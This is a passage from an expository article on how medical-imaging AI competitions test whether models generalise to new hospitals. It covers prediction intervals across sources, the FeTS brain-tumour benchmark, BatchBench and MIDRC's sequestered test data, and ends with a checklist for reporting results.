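Payette and colleagues also ranked the entries at each hospital, and the rankings didn't differ consistently between hospitals that had supplied training data and those that hadn't. The overall winner, FIT_1, came first on the scans from Vienna and from San Francisco. Only one of these hospitals had supplied training data, but both had used the same software to turn a series of flat MRI images into a three-dimensional picture. NVAUTO and FMRSK did similarly well on the scans from Zurich and Lausanne, which had both used a different program. With only four hospitals, this could be a coincidence.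 If it isn't, a new hospital's scans can resemble those from one training hospital more than scans from the training hospitals resemble each other.

### Does in-domain accuracy predict out-of-domain accuracy?

In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line* made it seem plausible that the best model on in-domain data would reliably be the best elsewhere, in which case outside test sets would hardly be needed for choosing between entries. The study compared in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy for thousands of models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, mostly on everyday photographs. It converted each accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. On this scale, for most pairs of datasets, the models' results fell close to a straight line.

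Suppose a change of source lowers every model by 0.5 on this scale. A model with 90% accuracy on the original source would get 78% on the new one, and a model with 95% would get 87%, so the better model stays ahead. For several remakes of well-known photo benchmarks, the line accounted for over 99% of the variation in out-of-domain results (R² above 0.99). R² was 0.98 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photos from new cameras, it was lower, at 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

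The hospital data in the study were an exception. On Camelyon17-WILDS, the tumour images from several hospitals, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is the level of guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation persisted after averaging over ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced it but didn't remove it. One possible cause is that the in-domain test images come from the same slides as the training images, which can inflate in-domain scores.

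In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that on several real datasets, models with higher in-domain scores had lower out-of-domain scores. They point out that in such cases, a researcher who chooses models by in-domain score will miss those that perform best out of domain and won't notice the pattern.

Shortcuts can reconcile the two findings. Suppose stain colour predicts tumour correctly in 95% of the training hospital's images but only 50% of images elsewhere, while cell shape predicts it correctly in 85% of images everywhere. If models differ mainly in how well they recognise cell shape, those that do better at the training hospital will also do better elsewhere, but if they differ mainly in how much they rely on colour, the ranking will reverse. Medical datasets often contain such shortcuts, so there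 is little reason to expect either pattern to hold for all medical tasks.

Newer medical results are mixed. In Rafferty and Rajan's 2025 chest X-ray study, a network's AUC on its own collection poorly predicted its AUC on the others. In *Auto-MD-bench*, from 2026, the best agents still beat the simple baseline at the new hospital. The three CXR-LT 2026 teams whose results Dong and colleagues analysed also kept their order on the American images. As a rough pattern, large differences in quality persist across sources more often than small ones do. The student competition fits this pattern, since the teams' scores differed by at most 0.075 on set C and by up to 0.36 on set D. But a reader couldn't predict the larger differences on set D from set C alone.

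### The sample size is the number of hospitals

Readers who trust the ranking may still want to know what score to expect at the next hospital. The number of hospitals in the test usually matters more than the number of patients for estimating a model's average score across hospitals.

Suppose a model's true score varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its scores for individual patients at one hospital vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. If k hospitals supply n patients each, the standard error of the overall mean is

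√(0.05²/k + 0.15²/(kn)).

With 1,000 patients from each of three hospitals, the standard error is 0.029. With 10,000 from each, it is still 0.029, because extra patients reduce only the second term, which was already tiny. Spreading the same 3,000 patients over 30 hospitals would reduce it to 0.010. Treating the 3,000 patients as one random sample would give 0.003, which is far too small whether they came from 3 hospitals or 30.

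*Touchstone Benchmark* (2024) compares algorithms for outlining abdominal organs on a test set of 5,903 CT scans from 11 hospitals. That is plenty of scans for comparing the algorithms at those hospitals, but for a claim about hospitals in general, the sample size is closer to 11.

A hospital that is thinking of using a model needs to know more than the average, because its own score may be well above or below it. If a model has been tested at k sources, with a mean score of m and a standard deviation of s between the sources, the 95% prediction interval for one new source is

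m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k).

The 1 under the root accounts for the new source's difference from the average, and the 1/k for error in estimating that average. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is large when k is small because a few scores give a poor estimate of the spread.

| Number of sources, k | Half-width of the interval, in multiples of s |
|---|---|
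| 2 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 2.37 |
| 25 | 2.10 |
| No limit | 1.96 |

The winner of the PhysioNet Challenge 2025 scored 0.468, 0.376 and 0.125 on its three test sources. The mean is 0.323 and the standard deviation 0.178, which gives a 95% prediction interval for a fourth source of 0.32 ± 4.97 × 0.178, or −0.56 to 1.21. The score can only lie between 0 and 1, so we can predict almost nothing about a fourth source from three that differ this much. More sources would narrow the interval only up to a point. With 25 sources and the same spread, it would still be ± 0.37, because the model does much better at some sources than at others.

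The same calculation for other results from 2022 and 2025 gives:

| Result | Scores on outside sources | 95% prediction interval for the next source |
|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2025, winner | 0.468, 0.376, 0.125 | 0.32 ± 0.88 |
| Chest X-ray networks trained on PadChest (mean AUC) | 0.549, 0.588, 0.813 | 0.65 ± 0.71 |
| PANDA, prostate biopsies (mean kappa) | 0.862, 0.868 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |

PANDA has only two outside sources, but its interval is narrow because the scores on them were almost the same. Two scores can also be close by luck, which makes the interval too narrow. The method accounts for this only across many such studies, where 95% of the intervals should contain the next score.

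### How far to trust the interval

The formula assumes that the tested sources are a random sample of those the claim is about, and that scores across sources follow a normal distribution. Neither assumption is quite true. Organisers use the collections they can get, and all three in the Chagas task were Brazilian. The interval is therefore an even weaker guide to performance at a hospital in Bolivia, where the patients and the ECG machines may differ in other ways. The winner also ranked first partly because of its scores on these sources, so its mean is probably a little too high.

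The normal distribution can't be right for a score that must lie between 0 and 1. One remedy is to convert each score p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), calculate the interval on that scale and convert back. For the Chagas winner this gives an interval from 0.004 to 0.98, which no longer contains impossible values but is about as uninformative as before.

A simpler calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the next source comes from the same pool as the three tested ones, each of the four is equally likely to have the lowest score. The winner would therefore have a one in four chance of scoring below its 0.125 on ELSA-Brasil at the next source. With 11 tested sources, the chance of falling below the worst result so far would be one in 12. This calculation still assumes that the sources are chosen at random, and no formula can correct for it if they aren't.

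The scores from each source also have to measure the same thing. If one hospital labels its cases carelessly, a model's low score there increases s, even though its answers may be correct. The interval will then be too wide for a hospital that wants to know how well the model works.

### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

The 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge tested models at far more institutions than the competitions above. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. The organisers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents. Five of the models were official entries, and the other 36 came from BraTS 2021, an earlier competition with the same training images. Each institution ran the models on its own MRI scans and returned the scores, so the images did not have to leave the hospital. The test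 covered 2,625 cases, and 24 of the institutions had supplied no training data and joined specifically for the test.

The models had to outline three overlapping regions: the whole tumour, its core, and the part that lights up after contrast agent is injected. They did well on average. The top-ranked model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most institutions, whereas earlier work had put agreement between human experts at about 0.83. Zenk and colleagues conclude that a large, varied training set can be enough for good results at new institutions.

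The best models had similar scores at any one institution, but the same model's score varied much more from one institution to another. A hospital choosing among the leading models would therefore learn more from testing them on its own patients than from their ranks.

Scores were noticeably lower at several institutions, including numbers 10, 11, 16 and 30, mainly for the tumour core and the contrast-enhanced region. Average scores fell moderately, but some individual outlines were badly wrong. In one case, the top model marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour. In another, it missed a small piece of tumour separate from the main mass. Such failures also occurred at institutions that had supplied training data, so unfamiliar hospitals can't be the only cause. Zenk and colleagues think current models may need adapting to individual institutions before hospitals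 use them widely.

The way the tumours were labelled makes both the good average and the weak results at some sites harder to interpret. Experts at the institutions that joined for the competition corrected outlines from a set of earlier BraTS models, much as the radiologists in COVID-19-20 corrected the output of an older program. A new model that resembles those earlier ones will tend to match the corrected labels. This may partly explain the high Dice scores, and it also makes the comparison with human experts too favourable to the models.

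Errors in the labels have the opposite effect. The organisers inspected 1,201 test cases from 16 institutions and excluded 125 that had major errors. They couldn't inspect the rest, which probably contain similar errors. More than half of the errors they found were in the 20% of inspected cases on which a leading model scored lowest. Low scores at an institution may therefore be due to the models' mistakes or to poor labels.

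### One model's advantage across 25 institutions

Zenk and colleagues released the score for every case, so others could check whether one model's advantage held across institutions. Dubey and Huo (2026) did this in *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control*. They compared model 10, the only official entry designed to cope with a change of data source, with each of the other four official entries on three tumour regions. These 12 comparisons used 2,178 cases from 25 institutions that the models had not seen in training.

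For each comparison, they proceeded as follows:

1. At each institution, they counted the cases in which model 10 had the higher Dice score.
2. They calculated the probability of a count at least that high if model 10 had an even chance of winning each case. Winning 28 cases out of 40, for instance, has a probability of about 0.008.
3. They combined the 25 probabilities into one test and used a stricter threshold to allow for the 12 comparisons.

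All 12 tests were significant, but each tested only whether model 10 had an advantage at one or more institutions, and a single institution with a very clear result can be enough. In a separate analysis, Dubey and Huo could establish that model 10 had an advantage at four or more of the 25 institutions in ten of the comparisons. For the other two, they could establish only a smaller number. The true numbers may be higher, since small institutions can't provide strong evidence on their own.

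Their results also contain evidence of reversals. One version of the test required every institution to have a probability of at most 0.803, and only five of the 12 comparisons passed. In each of the other seven, model 10 won fewer than half of the cases in at least one institution. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, especially at institutions with few patients.

Model 10 came ninth in the full ranking of 41 models, behind two of the four entries in this comparison. But it beat both of them in most cases at one or more institutions, in all three tumour regions. This can happen because the ranking also used the distance between outlines, and because a model can win most cases narrowly while losing a few badly. Dubey and Huo also chose their comparisons after the results were public. Still, a hospital that took the highest-ranked of these entries could have chosen one that did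 worse than model 10 on most of its patients.

### What would "diverse data" have to mean?

Kim and colleagues based their claim that their RadSum23 method "could generalize to diverse datasets" on only one outside source, Stanford. A single score can't show how much results vary between datasets, so it can't be used to calculate a prediction interval for the next one.

The claim that the method works on diverse datasets is too vague to test, which is a bigger problem than the number of sources. Poor results on reports from a third hospital would not contradict it. A testable claim would specify which hospitals it covers and what score counts as success, for example: "At 90% of American teaching hospitals, the method scores within five points of a model trained on that hospital's own reports." Testing the method at a random sample of American teaching hospitals could show this to be false.

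It would also take more hospitals than most shared tasks have. Suppose a share q of all the hospitals covered by the claim would count as successes. The chance that k randomly chosen hospitals are all successes is qᵏ. If all k do succeed, values of q for which this chance is below 5% become implausible, which leaves the following:

| Hospitals tested, all successful | Share of all hospitals where success is supported, with 95% confidence |
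|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% |
| 3 | At least 37% |
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 14 | At least 81% |
| 29 | At least 90% |

Even if Stanford had been chosen at random, one success there would thus support a claim about only 5% of hospitals. This estimate is pessimistic because it ignores the method's margin of success and anything we know about how similar hospitals are. But a researcher who wants to rely on that similarity has to specify how the hospitals are similar.

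Testing at many hospitals doesn't show that a result will carry over to the next one if the hospitals are all alike in the ways that affect the score. The 32 FeTS institutions were on six continents, but all their scans went through the same preparation steps, which aligned the images and removed the skull. A hospital that prepares its scans differently could get worse results than any of the 32. In FeTA, the same entry won in both Vienna and San Francisco, which are far apart but used the same software.

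"Diverse" test sources would therefore have to differ in particular characteristics, such as the scanner, software, disease severity or labelling rules, and someone would have to record these. Zenk and colleagues had little of this information about their test cases, which limited how well they could explain why some institutions had low scores. A hospital outside the study would have the same difficulty working out whether it resembles the institutions where the models did well or those where they did poorly.

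## How should a shared task be built and reported to test generalisation?

An organiser who wants to know whether methods work at new hospitals has to make several decisions before any team sees the data. Most of the choices that make the result easier to interpret use up labelled cases, which are expensive.

### Stating the claim

Organisers should first decide what claim the results will test. MICCAI's *Special Interest Group News* acknowledges that benchmarks in medical imaging "often reflect what data is available" and not necessarily what clinics need. An organiser who starts from a claim, such as "entries trained on Boston reports will work at other large American hospitals", knows which sources to look for and which results would count against it. This approach can take longer, because the right data may not exist yet. MICCAI's *Call for Challenges* for 2026 also accepted early proposals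 for 2027, because annotating a large dataset can take longer than the usual schedule allows.

Anyone claiming that a method generalises also has to define "generalise". *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 competition in outlining organs and tumours. Teams developed a method on seven tasks, then trained it, unchanged, on three tasks they hadn't known about. The winner, nnU-Net, came first in both phases and went on to win 33 of 53 further tasks. This is good evidence that the method can learn a new task from labelled examples, but it is little evidence of how a network trained at one hospital would perform at another, which is what matters to a hospital that can't retrain it.

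### Test sets and a local reference model

Organisers should include an in-domain test set alongside the out-of-domain ones, and use the same annotators, labelling rules and mix of cases for all of them. Otherwise a lower out-of-domain score may only mean that those cases were harder or labelled differently.

Matching can waste a lot of annotation. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on rating the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, in which three radiologists read each of 1,267 cases intended for the feedback and test sets. The organisers then dropped 256 of these cases, and with them 768 readings, to make the two sets alike in severity and demographics and bring them close to national figures. Matching an in-domain set to several outside sources would probably waste more. Matching can also remove differences that a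 hospital would face in practice, such as sicker patients, so the organiser should report scores on the unmatched cases too.

Testing on data from several outside hospitals is better than testing on data from one, because only the spread of scores across hospitals shows how much the score at a new hospital might differ. An organiser who can collect 1,000 outside cases could take 100 from each of ten hospitals. At an accuracy of 0.80, each hospital's score would then have a standard error of 0.04, compared with 0.013 if all the cases came from one hospital. The organiser would learn more about hospitals in general, at the expense of precision for each one, and would have to negotiate ten data agreements.

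A reference model trained on each outside source helps to separate unfamiliar data from hard cases. The n2c2/UW task came close to this by giving teams notes from the new hospitals in its last part. An organiser can also do it without releasing anything:

1. Split the patients from the outside source into five groups.
2. Train a standard model on four groups and test it on the fifth, then repeat until every group has been the test group once.
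3. Train the same standard model on the teams' training data and test it on all five groups.
4. Subtract this score from the one in step 2 to estimate what the model loses by learning elsewhere.

The reference model uses the outside cases for training without removing any from the test. But with 100 cases it would probably be too weak to be useful. The estimate also applies only to the standard model. An organiser who receives teams' training programs, as in the PhysioNet Challenges, could repeat the procedure for each leading entry, but this would take much more computing.

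### What may teams know about the source?

If hospitals would use the model exactly as delivered, teams should learn nothing about the outside source before they submit. If hospitals would first adjust the model to their own scans, the test should allow that. In test-time adaptation, a method adjusts to unlabelled test data, for example by measuring how bright a hospital's images usually are and correcting for it. Allowing this is fair if a hospital can collect a few hundred scans first, but too generous if it needs an answer for its first patient. Running every entry with and without adaptation would cover both cases for roughly twice the computing.

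If the organiser keeps the source of the test data secret, a team can't check whether its pretrained model was already trained on scans from the same hospital. The organiser could name the hospital once entries are final and ask teams to declare any known overlap then.

### One score or one per source?

Organisers should fix the metric and ranking rule before any results come in, because an organiser who chooses them afterwards can often choose the winner. The drawback is that mistakes discovered later have to stay. The Decathlon's outlines of liver vessels were found to be poor after the data had been released, but the organisers left the design unchanged. They judged that dropping that dataset would not have changed their conclusions.

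The rule also has to say how much each source counts. A pooled score treats all cases alike, so the largest hospital dominates it. In this invented example, three entries face 2,000 cases from three outside hospitals, and the scores are accuracies:

| Entry | Hospital 1 (1,600 cases) | Hospital 2 (300 cases) | Hospital 3 (100 cases) | Pooled | Average of hospitals | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
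| A | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.87** | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.84 | **0.80** | 0.66 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | **0.74** |

Each entry wins under one rule. Entry A has the best pooled score because it does well at hospital 1, which supplies 80% of the cases, so its poor results elsewhere have little effect. The pooled score is right only if future patients will come from these hospitals in these proportions. The average across hospitals is better for a claim about hospitals because it counts each one equally. The worst score matters most to someone who has to approve a model for all three hospitals.

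The average across hospitals and the worst hospital's score are noisier than the pooled score. Entry B's standard error is 0.008 for the pooled score but 0.017 for the average, because the 100 cases from hospital 3 carry a third of the weight in the average. The worst score is also biased downwards. If a model's true accuracy were 0.80 at each of ten hospitals with 100 cases each, its worst score would still be about 0.74 on average. An organiser can rank entries by any one of these figures, but readers also need the score from every hospital.

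A ranking can also give too much weight to the kinds of case that are most common. In the first phase of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, the brain task had three of the 13 regions to outline, so averaging over regions would have given it 23% of the weight instead of 14%, its equal share among the seven tasks. The organisers therefore averaged the ranks within each task first. When they later averaged over regions instead, the top three stayed the same.

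### BatchBench: four laboratories held out

*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026), a leaderboard from October 2026, follows much of this advice, and its published results show what happens when the rest is missing. It uses microscope images of cells that laboratories treated with chemical compounds and stained with dyes. A model has to use one image to identify which of 2,000 compounds the cells received. The images come from 13 laboratories with different microscopes and routines. Eight supply the training data, one supplies data for choosing settings, and four supply the out-of-domain test set.

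Teams submit a public repository with their training code and instructions for building a container. The server gives the program all the test images and the laboratory, batch and plate (a tray of cell samples) each came from, but not the answers. The program may adapt to the images before it predicts.

The main metric is accuracy over all 46,150 test images. Eight control compounds, which appear on every plate and have strong effects, supply 36% of these images. Another 293 compounds from a reference collection supply 55%, so these two subsets make up 91% of the test. The remaining compounds have only about 12 public images each. The table shows four of the eight starting entries:

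| Entry | All images | Control compounds | Reference compounds | Remaining compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no adaptation | 0.175 | 0.465 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| deepCORAL | 0.201 | 0.502 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| AdaBN | 0.244 | 0.646 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| ARM-BN | 0.260 | 0.665 | 0.035 | 0.004 |

AdaBN uses the same trained network as the first entry, but rescales its internal signals using averages from each test plate instead of the training images. ARM-BN also makes this adjustment during training. deepCORAL doesn't adapt to the test plates, but it is trained to produce similar signals across laboratories.

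About 92% of the leader's correct answers are for the eight control compounds. A program that recognised these perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 0.36 and take first place. AdaBN ranks above deepCORAL even though deepCORAL recognises the reference compounds almost twice as often. The stated chance level of 0.0005 is too low a baseline, because always answering with the same control compound would score about 0.045 if the eight are equally common. Topf and colleagues publish the subset scores because, as they acknowledge, two subsets dominate the metric.

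The mix of compounds alone can also change the overall score. Control compounds make up 51% of the public images. With the same accuracy on each subset, the first entry would score 0.24 on a test set with the public mix, compared with 0.175 on the actual one. Someone comparing the two scores could mistake the difference for a failure to generalise.

The paper doesn't report separate scores for each laboratory. They would help, but would be hard to compare because only two of the four test laboratories have images of the remaining compounds. A fair comparison needs the score for each type of compound at each laboratory.

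Topf and colleagues conclude that adaptation reduces the gap between familiar and new laboratories but doesn't close it. Adaptation clearly helps on the new laboratories' images, but the paper reports neither an in-domain score nor a score for a model trained on the four test laboratories, so the size of the gap is unknown. Adaptation might also have helped on images from familiar laboratories, because plates differ within a laboratory too. The very low scores on reference compounds may partly reflect compounds that hardly change the cells, which no model could recognise in images from any laboratory.

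The test set also comes from a public dataset, so keeping it private depends mainly on teams following the rules, which forbid training on data from the four laboratories or using models pretrained on it. Public training code makes violations easier to spot, except those in pretrained models.

### Private test data that outlast a competition

Collecting new outside data for every competition is expensive, so some organisations keep a private collection and test models on it for years. SzCORE, an open platform, does this for seizure detection. A larger example is the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection that began with COVID-19 scans. Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* reports that MIDRC had taken in 567,397 imaging studies by February 2025 and released 189,997 of them.

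MIDRC sets aside about a fifth of its data for testing. Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2023), in *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*, describe how it divides each new batch:

1. If a patient already has scans in the open or the private part, the new scans go to the same part.
2. The program groups the other patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity.
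3. Within each group, it randomly assigns about 80% of patients to the open part and 20% to the private part.

In a simulation with 5,000 patients, this method balanced most characteristics better than a simple random split, but not the rarest ones. For example, only 17 of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native, so the private part would contain three or four of them.

A developer with a finished model asks MIDRC to test it, specifying the clinical task and the intended patients. MIDRC runs the model on suitable private cases in an isolated computing environment, then reports the result to the developer and to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The developer never handles the cases, and MIDRC can draw a different sample for each request, so developers learn about the private cases more slowly from repeated scores.

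But this is an in-domain test for a developer who trained on the open part. The program puts patients from the same hospitals in both parts by design, so a shortcut that works at those hospitals would also work in the test. MIDRC already records where each patient came from, so it could reserve a few whole hospitals for the private part. The two parts would then match less well, and the open part would lose those hospitals' data.

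### Who checks the hidden answers?

Outsiders can't check hidden test labels for errors, as they can with public ones, so a wrong label may go unreported and an entry may lose points for a correct answer. This is a serious objection to hidden test sets, because even careful organisers make mistakes. In the FeTS brain-tumour competition, organisers found major errors in about a tenth of the test cases they inspected.

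An independent reviewer can check the answers beforehand. MICCAI's *Call for Lighthouse Challenges* (2023) offered funding to a few exemplary competitions and required a review of their data and annotations. This should catch careless work, but outsiders still have to trust the reviewers, and most competitions don't get such a review.

Organisers can also publish how the annotators worked and how well they agreed. In the COVID-19 severity competition, agreement between the radiologists' readings of the test cases was 0.68 to 0.74 on quadratically weighted kappa. The winner's agreement with the reference answers was 0.885, but each reference answer combined three readings and was therefore more reliable than any one of them, so the higher score doesn't prove that the winner beat the radiologists. Readers can see from the agreement figures that individual answers are uncertain, but they can't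 detect a mistake that all the annotators shared.

Publishing every entry's score on every case, without the answers, would make label errors easier to find. In FeTS, many of the label errors were in cases where a leading model did badly. An outsider could list the cases that all good entries failed and ask the organiser to re-examine them. The list would miss errors that the entries had learned to copy, and detailed scores can reveal answers if the competition is still running.

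Outsiders can check the answers properly only if they are released, but the set is then no longer hidden. A reasonable compromise is to use a set for a fixed period, then publish and replace it. Armato and colleagues report that the images from their competition are now public. This compromise works best for an organisation like MIDRC, which keeps receiving new cases. A team that spent years collecting one rare dataset has more reason to keep it hidden.

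### What the reporting rules require

The main standard for medical imaging competitions is BIAS, a guideline for reporting how organisers ran the task, where the data came from and how they scored the entries. MICCAI based its application form on BIAS. One design that uses the form, *Endoscopic Vision Challenge 2026* (2026), is 85 pages long.

On the form, organisers must distinguish the patients they want to draw conclusions about from the patients in the data, which is a step towards stating a claim. They must name the hospitals or explain why they can't, estimate annotation errors, justify the metric and ranking rule, and say how they will treat missing results. They must also say who can see the test answers, and when. But they don't have to include data from an outside source or give a separate score for each source.

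MICCAI also registers each accepted design publicly, an idea that its *Special Interest Group for Biomedical Image Analysis Challenges* says came from clinical trials. For 2026, organisers must justify and document any later change, for instance to the metric, and get it approved. They must also share their annotation protocol. MICCAI welcomes tests on different devices or populations but does not require them. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge 2027* (2026), a registered design, includes an extra task that teams won't know about, though its results won't count towards the ranking.

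These rules make it harder for organisers to quietly change the ranking method after seeing the results. They don't make a weak design informative, because an organiser can follow all of them and still test on data from only one hospital.

Benchmarks for medical language models need more improvement. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited 56 of them with MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria. A language model suggested scores from each benchmark's documents, and researchers checked and corrected them. Missing information counted as a failure, so the audit measures what developers documented, which may be less than what they actually did.

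According to the main text, 49 of the 56 benchmarks (88%) failed to address contamination. In the appendix, 45% didn't mention it, 48% looked for it but didn't deal with what they found, and 7% looked for it and dealt with what they found. These figures are inconsistent, but under either set, at most about one benchmark in eight took adequate steps.

MedCheck also has a criterion for generalisation to unseen data. A benchmark can meet it with either a careful split between training and test data or a test on a new source, so it could earn full marks with in-domain data alone. The criterion wasn't among the three that the paper singles out as weakest in its group, which were checks of reasoning, of robustness to altered inputs and of whether models express uncertainty, but this doesn't show that benchmarks test on new sources.

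A task also earns credit on the list for restricting access to test data, which protects against contamination, and for making data fully public. These two goals conflict when the test answers are hidden, at least until the organiser retires the test set, although Chen and colleagues argue that high standards in one area support the others.

### What a results table needs

Before a reader can judge a claim of generalisation, the results table and its notes must contain:

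- the claim, and the sources used for training, feedback and testing;
- every entry's score on the in-domain test set and on each outside source, with the number of patients and cases and the prevalence;
- separate scores for each important type of case, if a few types make up most of the test;
- for each source, the score of a useless program and of a reference model trained there;
- confidence intervals for the scores and for the gaps between neighbouring entries;
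- what each entry had from the outside source before its final predictions, including unlabelled cases and any known overlap with pretraining data;
- how well annotators agreed on each source;
- the ranking rule, the date the organiser fixed it, any later changes, and the number of missing results.
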